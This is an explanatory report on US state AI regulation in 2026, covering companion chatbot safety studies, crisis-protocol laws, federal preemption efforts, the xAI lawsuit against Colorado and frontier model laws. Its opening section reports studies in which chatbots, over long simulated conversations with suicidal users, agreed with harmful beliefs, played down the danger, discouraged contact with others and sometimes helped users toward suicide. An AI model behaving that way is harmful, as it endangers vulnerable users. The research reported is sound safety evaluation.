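Most experiments use a single scripted question, according to the same review, whereas Sewell Setzer III had talked to a Character.AI chatbot for months. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) came closer to that situation by simulating 960 conversations of 20 turns each. An AI model played six users, from teenagers to an elderly person. The user had suicidal thoughts in half of the conversations and a suicide plan in the rest.

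A second AI model checked the replies for nine kinds of harmful behaviour, including agreeing with harmful beliefs, playing down the danger and discouraging contact with other people. One reply could contain several of these.

| Chatbot | Harmful behaviours per conversation (average) | Conversations with five or more |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI and Replika | 12.0 to 17.4 | 58% to 95% |
| Grok 4.3 | 12.0 | 65% to 100% |
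| Gemini 3.1 Pro | about 4.5 | 28% to 43% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.1 | 10% to 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.4 | 10% to 23% |

Gemini's average can be calculated from the other averages and the overall figure of 5.0 for the four general chatbots. The last column gives a single published range for both GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.

The companion apps did badly at both stages. When the user had a plan, they were also much more likely to glorify suicide or help the user move towards it. Even the two safest chatbots gave at least one harmful reply in nearly half their conversations.

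In long conversations, Claude was the safest and Grok was among the worst, which almost reverses the ranking from single questions. In the RAND test, which used single questions, Claude gave the most direct answers and Grok the fewest, which might suggest that Grok was more cautious. The two teams tested different versions of the models, which could explain part of the difference. But a chatbot can also refuse a dangerous question and still agree throughout a long conversation that a user's life is hopeless. Regulators who tested only single questions could easily approve a chatbot that is unsafe in long conversations.

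Liao and colleagues count a conversation as harmful if it contains even one harmful reply, whether or not the chatbot also gave the user a hotline number. A chatbot could therefore meet the referral duty in a crisis protocol law such as California's and still fail this test.

The study has important limits. Its users were simulated, with Singaporean language and backgrounds, so Americans might get different replies. Six experts reviewed the definitions of harmful behaviour, but an AI model applied them to the transcripts. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) describes another test, VERA-MH, for which clinicians rated 90 simulated conversations themselves. That is slower, but it checks whether the AI's judgements match those of professionals.

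### Before and after California's law

No one seems to have measured chatbots' replies just before and just after SB 243 took effect on 1 January 2026. The RAND team tested its five chatbots about ten weeks afterwards, but to compare websites with APIs, not to study the law. Liao and colleagues write that no mandatory safety standards exist specifically for companion chatbots, which overlooks the laws of California and New York.

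Comparing the two RAND studies wouldn't show how the law affected chatbot safety. The chatbots declined the most dangerous questions in 2025 and answered 4.6% of them directly on public websites in 2026, but the later study tested five chatbots instead of three, and every model was new. Companies also had other reasons to change their products between the two tests, including the lawsuits over suicides.

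Comparing users in California with users elsewhere would also be difficult, because a company may find it simpler to change its chatbot for the whole country. The two groups would then see the same replies even if the law had a large effect. The reports that operators must send to California from July 2027 won't solve the problem, since they will contain no figures from before the law.

Researchers have a better opportunity to measure the effects of the next laws. Companion chatbot laws take effect in Oregon and Washington on 1 January 2027, and in Idaho and Nebraska six months later. Researchers could record how chatbots reply in those states before the laws take effect and repeat the test afterwards, though only a few weeks remain before the January laws.

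### Reminders that a chatbot is not human

California and New York require regular reminders that a companion chatbot is not human. No trial seems to have tested whether these reminders protect users.

Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argued in the journal *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* that requiring chatbots to remind users they aren't human could do harm. People who seek out a companion chatbot usually know already that it is a machine, so they learn nothing new from a reminder. A lonely user could also find it painful to hear that their main source of support isn't a person. The argument draws on research about how people relate to chatbots, not on a test of the reminders, so it supports testing them more than repealing the laws.

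A chatbot company could test the reminder fairly easily by showing it to half of its adult users, chosen at random, in a state that doesn't require it. Researchers could then compare how long the two groups kept talking and how they felt a few weeks later. A notice at the start of a conversation may work differently from one that interrupts a conversation about suicide, and the test could measure each separately.

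### New York City's hiring law

An older New York City law suggests that rules relying on companies to disclose information may produce little disclosure. Since July 2023, the city has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission a yearly bias audit and publish a summary. For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18, or fewer than 5%, and notices to job applicants from 13.

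The other 373 employers were not necessarily breaking the law. The law covers only tools that replace a human decision or substantially assist it, and employers judge for themselves whether their tools qualify. An outsider can't tell whether an employer with no audit on its website uses no such tool, has decided that its tool falls outside the definition, or is ignoring the law.

The state comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement in December 2025. The city had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies. Most of the auditors' test calls to the city's complaints line never reached the department responsible for the law.

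Some state AI laws have the same weakness. SB 243's duties towards minors depend on what the operator knows about a user's age, and many election laws depend on what an advertiser intended. Others are much easier to check. Anyone can see whether a chatbot operator has published its crisis protocol, as California requires, and a researcher could count missing protocols as the students counted missing audits.

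### Costs to companies

No study seems to have measured what the state AI laws have cost companies. The average cost per law is probably low, because most of these laws put no duties on private developers or deployers. But a few could be expensive for the companies they cover. The Star reported in 2025 that some therapy apps had blocked users in states that ban AI therapy, which loses them business.

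The blocking of those users is also some of the clearest evidence that a state AI law has changed a company's behaviour, though it is anecdotal. Nobody seems to have followed the users to find out whether they turned to a human therapist, a general chatbot or nothing.

### How common intimate deepfakes are

Thorn, a non-profit that works against child sexual abuse, surveyed 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20 for *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025). One in eight knew somebody who had been the target of a nude deepfake, and one in 17 said it had happened to them. That is about 70 people, or fewer than two per state on average. The survey can show that the problem is widespread, but would have to be many times larger to compare states with different laws.

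Reports to the national tip line about AI-made images of children rose steeply between 2024 and 2025, while many states were passing laws against such images. The rise doesn't show that the laws failed, because image generators became better and easier to use over the same period, and the number of reports also rises when companies search harder for the images.

Umbach and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery*, surveyed more than 16,000 people in ten countries, including the United States. Of those surveyed, 2.2% said they had been victims of such imagery, and 1.8% admitted making, sharing or threatening to share it. People in countries with specific laws against it still reported both, which the researchers took as a sign that the laws did not deter people adequately. The survey can't show whether the numbers would have been higher without those laws, and it was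 too early to test most of the American laws, which date from 2024 or later.

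## Whether federal pressure has slowed the states

The Yomiuri contrasted busy state legislatures with a federal government that opposed their laws. Federal pressure has since helped to stop or weaken bills in several Republican-led states, especially bills on frontier models. There is much less evidence that it has reduced the total number of state AI laws. The administration said it would not interfere with laws that protect children.

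### Attempts in Congress in 2025

The 2025 budget bill's ban on state AI laws would have lasted ten years. The Senate's version tied it to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) programme, which pays states to extend internet access.

The bill would have added $500 million to BEAD, 1.2% of the programme's existing $42.45 billion. Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, opposed the ban. In *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding*, she argued that federal officials could use the bill to withdraw grants they had already promised and offer them again with the ban attached. If so, a state that wanted to keep its AI laws could have lost its whole grant, not just its share of the new money. Ted Cruz, the committee's Republican chairman, said the conditions would apply more narrowly.

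In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. By November, Republicans were seeking support for a similar measure, according to Quinlan's *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025). They hoped to put it in the annual defence bill, but the Institute for Family Studies reports that this attempt also failed.

### The executive order of December 2025

In an order of 11 December 2025, Trump told the attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state laws that were more than "minimally burdensome". The Commerce Department had until 11 March 2026 to list "onerous" state laws and refer them to the task force. According to Telecompetitor, a telecommunications news site, the department was to look for laws that make AI models "alter their truthful outputs" or that violate the Constitution by forcing companies to disclose information.

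The order also threatened to deny states with onerous laws their "non-deployment" funds, the BEAD money left over after a state has paid for its new networks. About $21 billion was at stake nationwide, roughly half of the programme. Levy (2026) reported in *Just months after Trump warned states not to regulate AI* that the threat extended to other federal grants.

According to Brennen, the order listed child safety and data centres among the subjects on which the federal government should not preempt state law. The White House also said it would not target laws that protect consumers or prevent fraud. Most of the laws the Yomiuri highlighted, such as California's crisis protocol for chatbots and Arkansas's ban on sexual deepfakes, were therefore unlikely targets.

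### Has any state been sued or lost money?

The federal government has joined one lawsuit against a state AI law and supported another. It does not seem to have started one itself.

xAI sued Colorado's attorney general, Philip Weiser, on 9 April 2026 over the state's 2024 law on high-risk AI, and the Justice Department joined the case as a plaintiff on 24 April. This appears to be the first time since the order that the government has tried to overturn a state AI law, according to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026), a law firm's note.

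The 2024 law required companies to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination", meaning that an AI system treats people worse because of characteristics such as race or sex. It exempted systems meant to increase diversity or make up for past discrimination. The Justice Department (2026) argued that both the duty and the exemption violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. xAI made the same claim and others, including that the law restricted free speech.

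The judge let the government join the case under the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which allows the United States to enter any equal protection case that the attorney general certifies as important to the public. The government therefore did not need the executive order to join. The act would be harder to use against laws on frontier models or chatbots, because such laws have little to do with discrimination.

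No judge had ruled on these arguments by mid-November 2026, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*. Colorado agreed to pause enforcement. Under the court's order, Weiser can't act on any violation that happens before the court rules on xAI's request to block the law, or in the 14 days after that ruling. The order protects every company, not only xAI, and also covers any law that replaced the 2024 one during the same legislative session.

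In August the Justice Department also filed in support of xAI's challenge to Minnesota's nudification ban (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). An appeals court later put the ban on hold. The ban protects children as well as adults from fake nude images, so the administration's promise to spare child safety laws doesn't guarantee that it will stay out of every case involving one.

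Levy overlooked the Colorado case when writing in June that the White House had given no sign of going to court against a state AI law. The government had joined that case seven weeks earlier.

No state seems to have lost broadband money over an AI law. The Commerce Department had not yet published its list of onerous state AI laws when Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* appeared in spring 2026. NTIA, the responsible agency, also postponed its guidance on which states could use their non-deployment funds, saying it needed more time to review comments (Broadband Breakfast, *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding*, 2026). The agency's head later promised the guidance for the summer. Stateside's *Broadband Funding Advances, Digital Equity Returns*, a lobbying firm's update, reported that it was still unclear how the department would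 enforce the threat, and that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had told senators in February that states would keep the money.

The delay may have suited the administration. If a list had been published, most states would have known that their laws were safe, and the others would have had something definite to challenge in court. Without one, any legislator proposing an AI bill had to consider whether it might cost the state money.

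### The 2026 framework and bills in Congress

Only Congress can preempt the full range of state AI laws. On 20 March 2026 the White House published a "national policy framework" asking Congress to do so. The framework also called for federal laws to protect children, intellectual property and free speech. Technology companies and venture capitalists praised it, while legislators in states with leading AI laws objected to losing their rules on safety and discrimination, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump AI Framework Irks State Lawmakers Fearing Weaker Rules* (2026).

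In June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill that would preempt state laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. It was narrower than the 2025 ban, which would have lasted ten years. The draft covered state laws on the development of AI, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). It would clearly put frontier model laws at risk, but a law against sharing a sexual deepfake would probably survive because it concerns what a person does with AI. Chatbot laws would be harder to classify, since a duty to detect suicidal remarks affects how a company builds its product.

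The draft met heavy criticism from both parties. A safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Another proposal, by the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn, would let states keep stronger protections for children and consumers, according to the Institute for Family Studies. Federal law would then set only a minimum.

By September, members of Congress had introduced dozens of bills to regulate AI or help the industry grow (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). In *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, McDaniel (2026) found more willingness to regulate AI development but no quick path to a law. No general preemption law seems to have passed by early December. Bills still pending when this Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse.

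The administration has also kept up its own campaign. In July it issued a proposal against state AI laws that it considered ideological, singling out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which the state had already repealed (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*). In November the Justice Department set up another AI task force, this one to coordinate criminal and civil cases involving AI (Dille, 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*). Its work could therefore overlap with that of state prosecutors without threatening state laws.

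### What the counts can show

Between the first halves of 2025 and 2026, Brennen's count of new AI laws fell by only 10%, from 121 to 109, but the number of states passing them fell by 26%, from 39 to 29. The average number of laws per state that passed any rose from 3.1 to 3.8.

Brennen thinks federal pressure may have reduced the number of states involved. That is possible, but part of the drop is due to the legislative calendar. Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota all passed AI laws in the first half of 2025 but hold regular sessions only in odd-numbered years, which could account for four of the ten missing states. A comparison with the first half of 2024 would avoid this problem, though far fewer legislators were interested in AI then.

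By July 2025, all but five states had also passed laws on sexual deepfakes, the most common kind of AI law, so the number of new deepfake laws was likely to fall whatever Trump did.

Other changes could have hidden an effect of federal pressure. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told Levy that legislators introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025. Lawsuits over suicides were also adding to the demand for chatbot laws. Without federal pressure, the number of new laws might have risen instead of falling slightly. A before-and-after count can't separate these causes, because they all changed within the same few months.

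Comparing Republican states with Democratic ones is a better test. If party loyalty mattered most, Republican states should have held back more. The difference was small. By July, AI laws had passed in 61% of the states where Republicans held the governorship and both legislative chambers, and in 69% of those where Democrats did.

If the threat to broadband funding mattered most, the states with the most BEAD funding should have been less likely to pass AI laws. States without a new AI law had an average of $920.9 million, and states with one had $742.2 million. The first group included California, which has a very large grant and had not yet passed an AI law that year. California passed several in September, so it is more useful to count it in the second group. The averages are then about $874 million for states without a new law and $780 million for states with one, which cuts the gap almost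 in half. Brennen's article reverses these last two figures, as its own earlier averages show.

Both tests could easily miss an effect of federal pressure. The BEAD figures cover whole grants, although the order threatened only the non-deployment part, and the count includes bills that legislatures weakened before passing them.

### What the exemption changed

The subjects of the laws may be better evidence of the effect of federal pressure than their number. In two of the areas the order exempted, states remained active in 2026. Companion chatbots became the most common subject, and the number of new data centre laws held steady. Broad laws against algorithmic discrimination, which the administration attacked most often, almost disappeared.

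Brennen thinks both exempt subjects would have attracted attention anyway, but that the exemption may have reassured legislators. MultiState's *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws* similarly describes chatbot laws as a safer path for states worried about federal action. The exemption probably mattered most to Republican legislators, who could vote for a chatbot bill without opposing the president.

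States also began retreating from discrimination laws before the order. Levy reports that governors had vetoed or otherwise stopped earlier, broader bills because they thought the bills were too hard on the industry.

### Bills in Republican-led states

The clearest evidence that the pressure worked comes from individual bills.

| State | Bill | Federal pressure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah | safety rules for frontier models | White House memo opposing it | died |
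| Tennessee | frontier models and companion chatbots | White House intervention | lost its frontier model rules |
| Florida | AI "Bill of Rights" | the House speaker cited Trump's position | passed the Senate, blocked in the House |
| Missouri | liability for harm caused by AI | possible loss of $900 million in broadband money | met opposition |

Utah offers the strongest evidence that federal pressure has slowed a state. The White House sent legislators a one-sentence memo saying it was "categorically opposed" to a bill that resembled the frontier model laws of California and New York. Melissa McKay of the Child First Policy Center, a Utah group that supported the bill, told Axios (*White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny*) that the memo had created enough confusion to doom it. McKay is not neutral, but the memo named the bill and arrived in the middle of the session, shortly before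 the bill failed.

In Tennessee, Senator Ken Yager, a Republican, promoted a bill on frontier models and chatbots at a hearing on 24 March. Two weeks later he supported an amendment that removed the section on frontier models. The change fits the order's exemption almost exactly, since the part about chatbots and children stayed in. If the shorter bill passed, a count of laws would not show the change.

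The evidence from Florida is weaker. The House speaker, Daniel Perez, refused to bring up the bill, saying Trump wanted AI regulation left to Washington. Perez may have believed this, or it may have been a convenient reason to block a bill backed by Governor Ron DeSantis, a fellow Republican. DeSantis replied that the federal government wasn't acting. The bill Perez blocked included parental controls for companion chatbots, a kind of measure the order had exempted.

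In Missouri, the threat to broadband funding could work even if no one carries it out, because opponents of the AI bill could point to the risk of losing $900 million. MultiState says a frontier model bill in Nebraska also stalled or lost some of its provisions after federal pressure.

Republicans lead all of these states. This can be consistent with the small party difference in Brennen's figures, because those figures count any AI law. A Republican legislature could drop a frontier model bill, pass a chatbot bill and still be among the 29 active states.

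In early March, 50 Republican state legislators wrote to Trump that they were "deeply concerned" about officials pressing Utah and other states to abandon AI bills. They argued that state action was consistent with conservative principles.

### Frontier model laws in three states

The White House has opposed frontier model laws more consistently than any other state AI law except Colorado's. California and New York passed theirs in 2025, and Illinois did so in 2026, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) by the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank.

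The laws target disasters, such as an AI system helping someone make a biological weapon or shut down a power grid. All three require the developers of the largest models to write a plan, called a safety framework, for managing such risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. They mostly let each company decide what its plan contains. If a developer promises to test each new model for its ability to help make weapons, the law makes it harder to skip the test quietly, but doesn't define what result would be too dangerous.

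| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | yes | yes | yes |
| Reports of serious incidents | yes | yes | yes |
| Yearly independent audit | no | no | yes |

The Illinois audit checks whether a company follows its own policies, which a state can't easily verify from the company's account alone. An auditor still can't do much if the company fully complies with a weak policy.

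New York's law may have started out stricter. The Institute for Family Studies describes a duty to report incidents within 72 hours and a ban on releasing any model that creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as 100 serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. That description follows the bill as passed in 2025, before the amendments the governor negotiated. The American Enterprise Institute describes all three laws as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, so the ban probably did not survive.

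Federal opposition didn't stop Illinois, where the bill passed with nearly unanimous support from both parties. Its sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, a Democrat, told Levy, "we're pretty independent". Connecticut adopted only the part of the model that protects frontier developers' employees who report wrongdoing.

Axios expected the administration to challenge the California and New York laws first. As of early December, the federal government does not seem to have sued over either. StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026) reports that Letitia James, the state's attorney general, created a unit in November to enforce state AI laws and investigate harm. The RAISE Act takes effect six weeks after that announcement.

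The administration accepts that frontier models can be dangerous. Brennen notes that the administration has restricted or delayed the release of some advanced models on national security grounds. Its dispute with the states is therefore partly about who should control these models, as well as how strictly.

### Colorado's law on automated decisions

Trump's order named only one state law, Colorado's 2024 law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The law applied to AI systems used for important decisions, such as who gets a job, a mortgage or a university place. Developers and deployers had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Deployers also had to assess their systems' risks and keep records of the assessments.

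The state replaced that law in May 2026, before it had taken effect. The new one, SB 26-189, covers automated tools that "materially influence" decisions on education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential public services. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) gives the main duties. Developers must tell deployers what a tool is for, what kinds of data it was trained on and where it is known to fail. Both developers and deployers must keep records for at least three years.

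Suppose a bank uses software to score loan applications and rejects a woman because the software confused her with somebody who owes money. Under the new law, the bank must tell her that it uses such a tool and, within 30 days of the refusal, explain in plain language what part the tool played. She can ask for her data, have the error corrected and request a human review. Unlike the earlier law, the new one doesn't require the bank to check in advance whether the software treats some groups unfairly. If the software does discriminate against her, she would have to rely on existing discrimination law.

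*Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, objects that the replacement removed many important safety and testing requirements. The replacement is also enforced more gently. Only the attorney general can enforce it, and until 2030 a company must get 60 days' notice and a chance to correct the violation where that is possible. But one provision is stricter than a company might expect. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), a contract can't make one party pay for another's discriminatory use of these tools.

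Colorado's replacement law officially takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the pause in xAI's lawsuit also covers this law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that the case could delay the law. xAI has until 28 days after Colorado finishes its detailed rules to file its request to block the law. The state would probably take no action against a bank that broke the law in early January, even if Colorado later won the case.

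The timing suggests that federal pressure could have caused the change. Legislators introduced the replacement on 1 May, one week after the Justice Department joined the lawsuit, and the governor signed it on 14 May. Holland & Knight links the new law to months of legal and political pressure.

Pressure within Colorado to change the law began well before Trump's order. Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, expressed reservations when he signed the original law in 2024. Legislators failed to agree on amendments in their regular session of 2025 and again in a special session that August. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* describes several years of negotiations and many technology companies' fears that the law would drive business away from the state. The court order of 27 April mentioned a possible replacement four days before anyone introduced the bill, so a deal was probably close by then.

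The final votes were 34 to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House. Federal pressure may have helped the two sides settle, but Colorado would probably have narrowed the law anyway, because it was due to take effect on 30 June and the governor wanted it changed.

### The argument about a patchwork

The White House says state laws form a patchwork, with different rules for companies to follow in each state. David Sacks, then its AI adviser, spoke of "fifty states going in fifty different directions" and cited 1,200 AI bills introduced in 2026. Trump argued that a confusing mix of state rules was too great a risk for an industry spending trillions of dollars and competing with China.

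A patchwork of state laws costs companies money because they need lawyers to read each law and engineers to build any differences into their products. A large company can spread those costs over millions of users, but a small one may avoid a state altogether, as the makers of some therapy apps have done.

The Institute for Family Studies tested the argument in its review of 276 state laws. Only 33, or 12%, contained rules specifically for developers or deployers, and they came from 12 states. Many of the others required nothing of companies, such as the 43 laws with budget items for AI, on subjects from university courses to wildfire forecasting. The institute concluded that states share concerns such as safety, transparency and accountability, and that their laws could serve as a model for a federal one.

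This is a good answer to the figure of 1,200, which counts bills, since most of them never become law. It is less convincing as proof that the laws agree, because states with the same concern can still write incompatible rules. Montana and Alabama both restrict election deepfakes, for example, but their laws apply to different people, cover different periods, and use different tests of intent.

The study also ends before the chatbot laws of 2026, which are the best example for the patchwork argument. From 2027, a companion chatbot used by teenagers will have to remind them every hour in Washington, and every three hours in California, that it is not human. Colorado will require it to estimate users' ages, while California's SB 243 doesn't require any age check. A company can meet both reminder rules by using the hourly one everywhere, but if it settled every difference by following the strictest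 state, that state would have a large influence over products in the other 49.

Far fewer states regulate frontier models. Three have such laws, and a developer could probably write one safety framework for all of them and add the audit Illinois requires. The case for a single federal rule is therefore weaker for frontier models, where the White House has pushed hardest, than for chatbots, which the order let the states continue to regulate.

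The two sides also disagree less than their slogans suggest. The Institute for Family Studies accepts that preemption is a normal part of American law and that a carefully written federal standard could be useful. It objects to preemption broad enough to remove existing protections without replacing them.

### What the public wants

The full title of the institute's paper says that state policies reveal "what Americans want". Laws are only indirect evidence of that, because legislators also listen to companies, campaigners and their own party leaders. An opinion poll would measure it more directly, but the question would have to be about preemption specifically, because someone who wants AI regulated may not care whether the rules come from Washington or from their state.

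The Senate's 99 to 1 vote, the near-unanimous vote in Illinois and the letter from 50 Republican legislators show that state AI laws have support in both parties. News reports in September 2026 said that 23 states were urging Congress to act on AI. A state can want federal action and still want to keep its own laws, because Congress could set national minimum standards, as Blackburn's proposal would, and let states go further.
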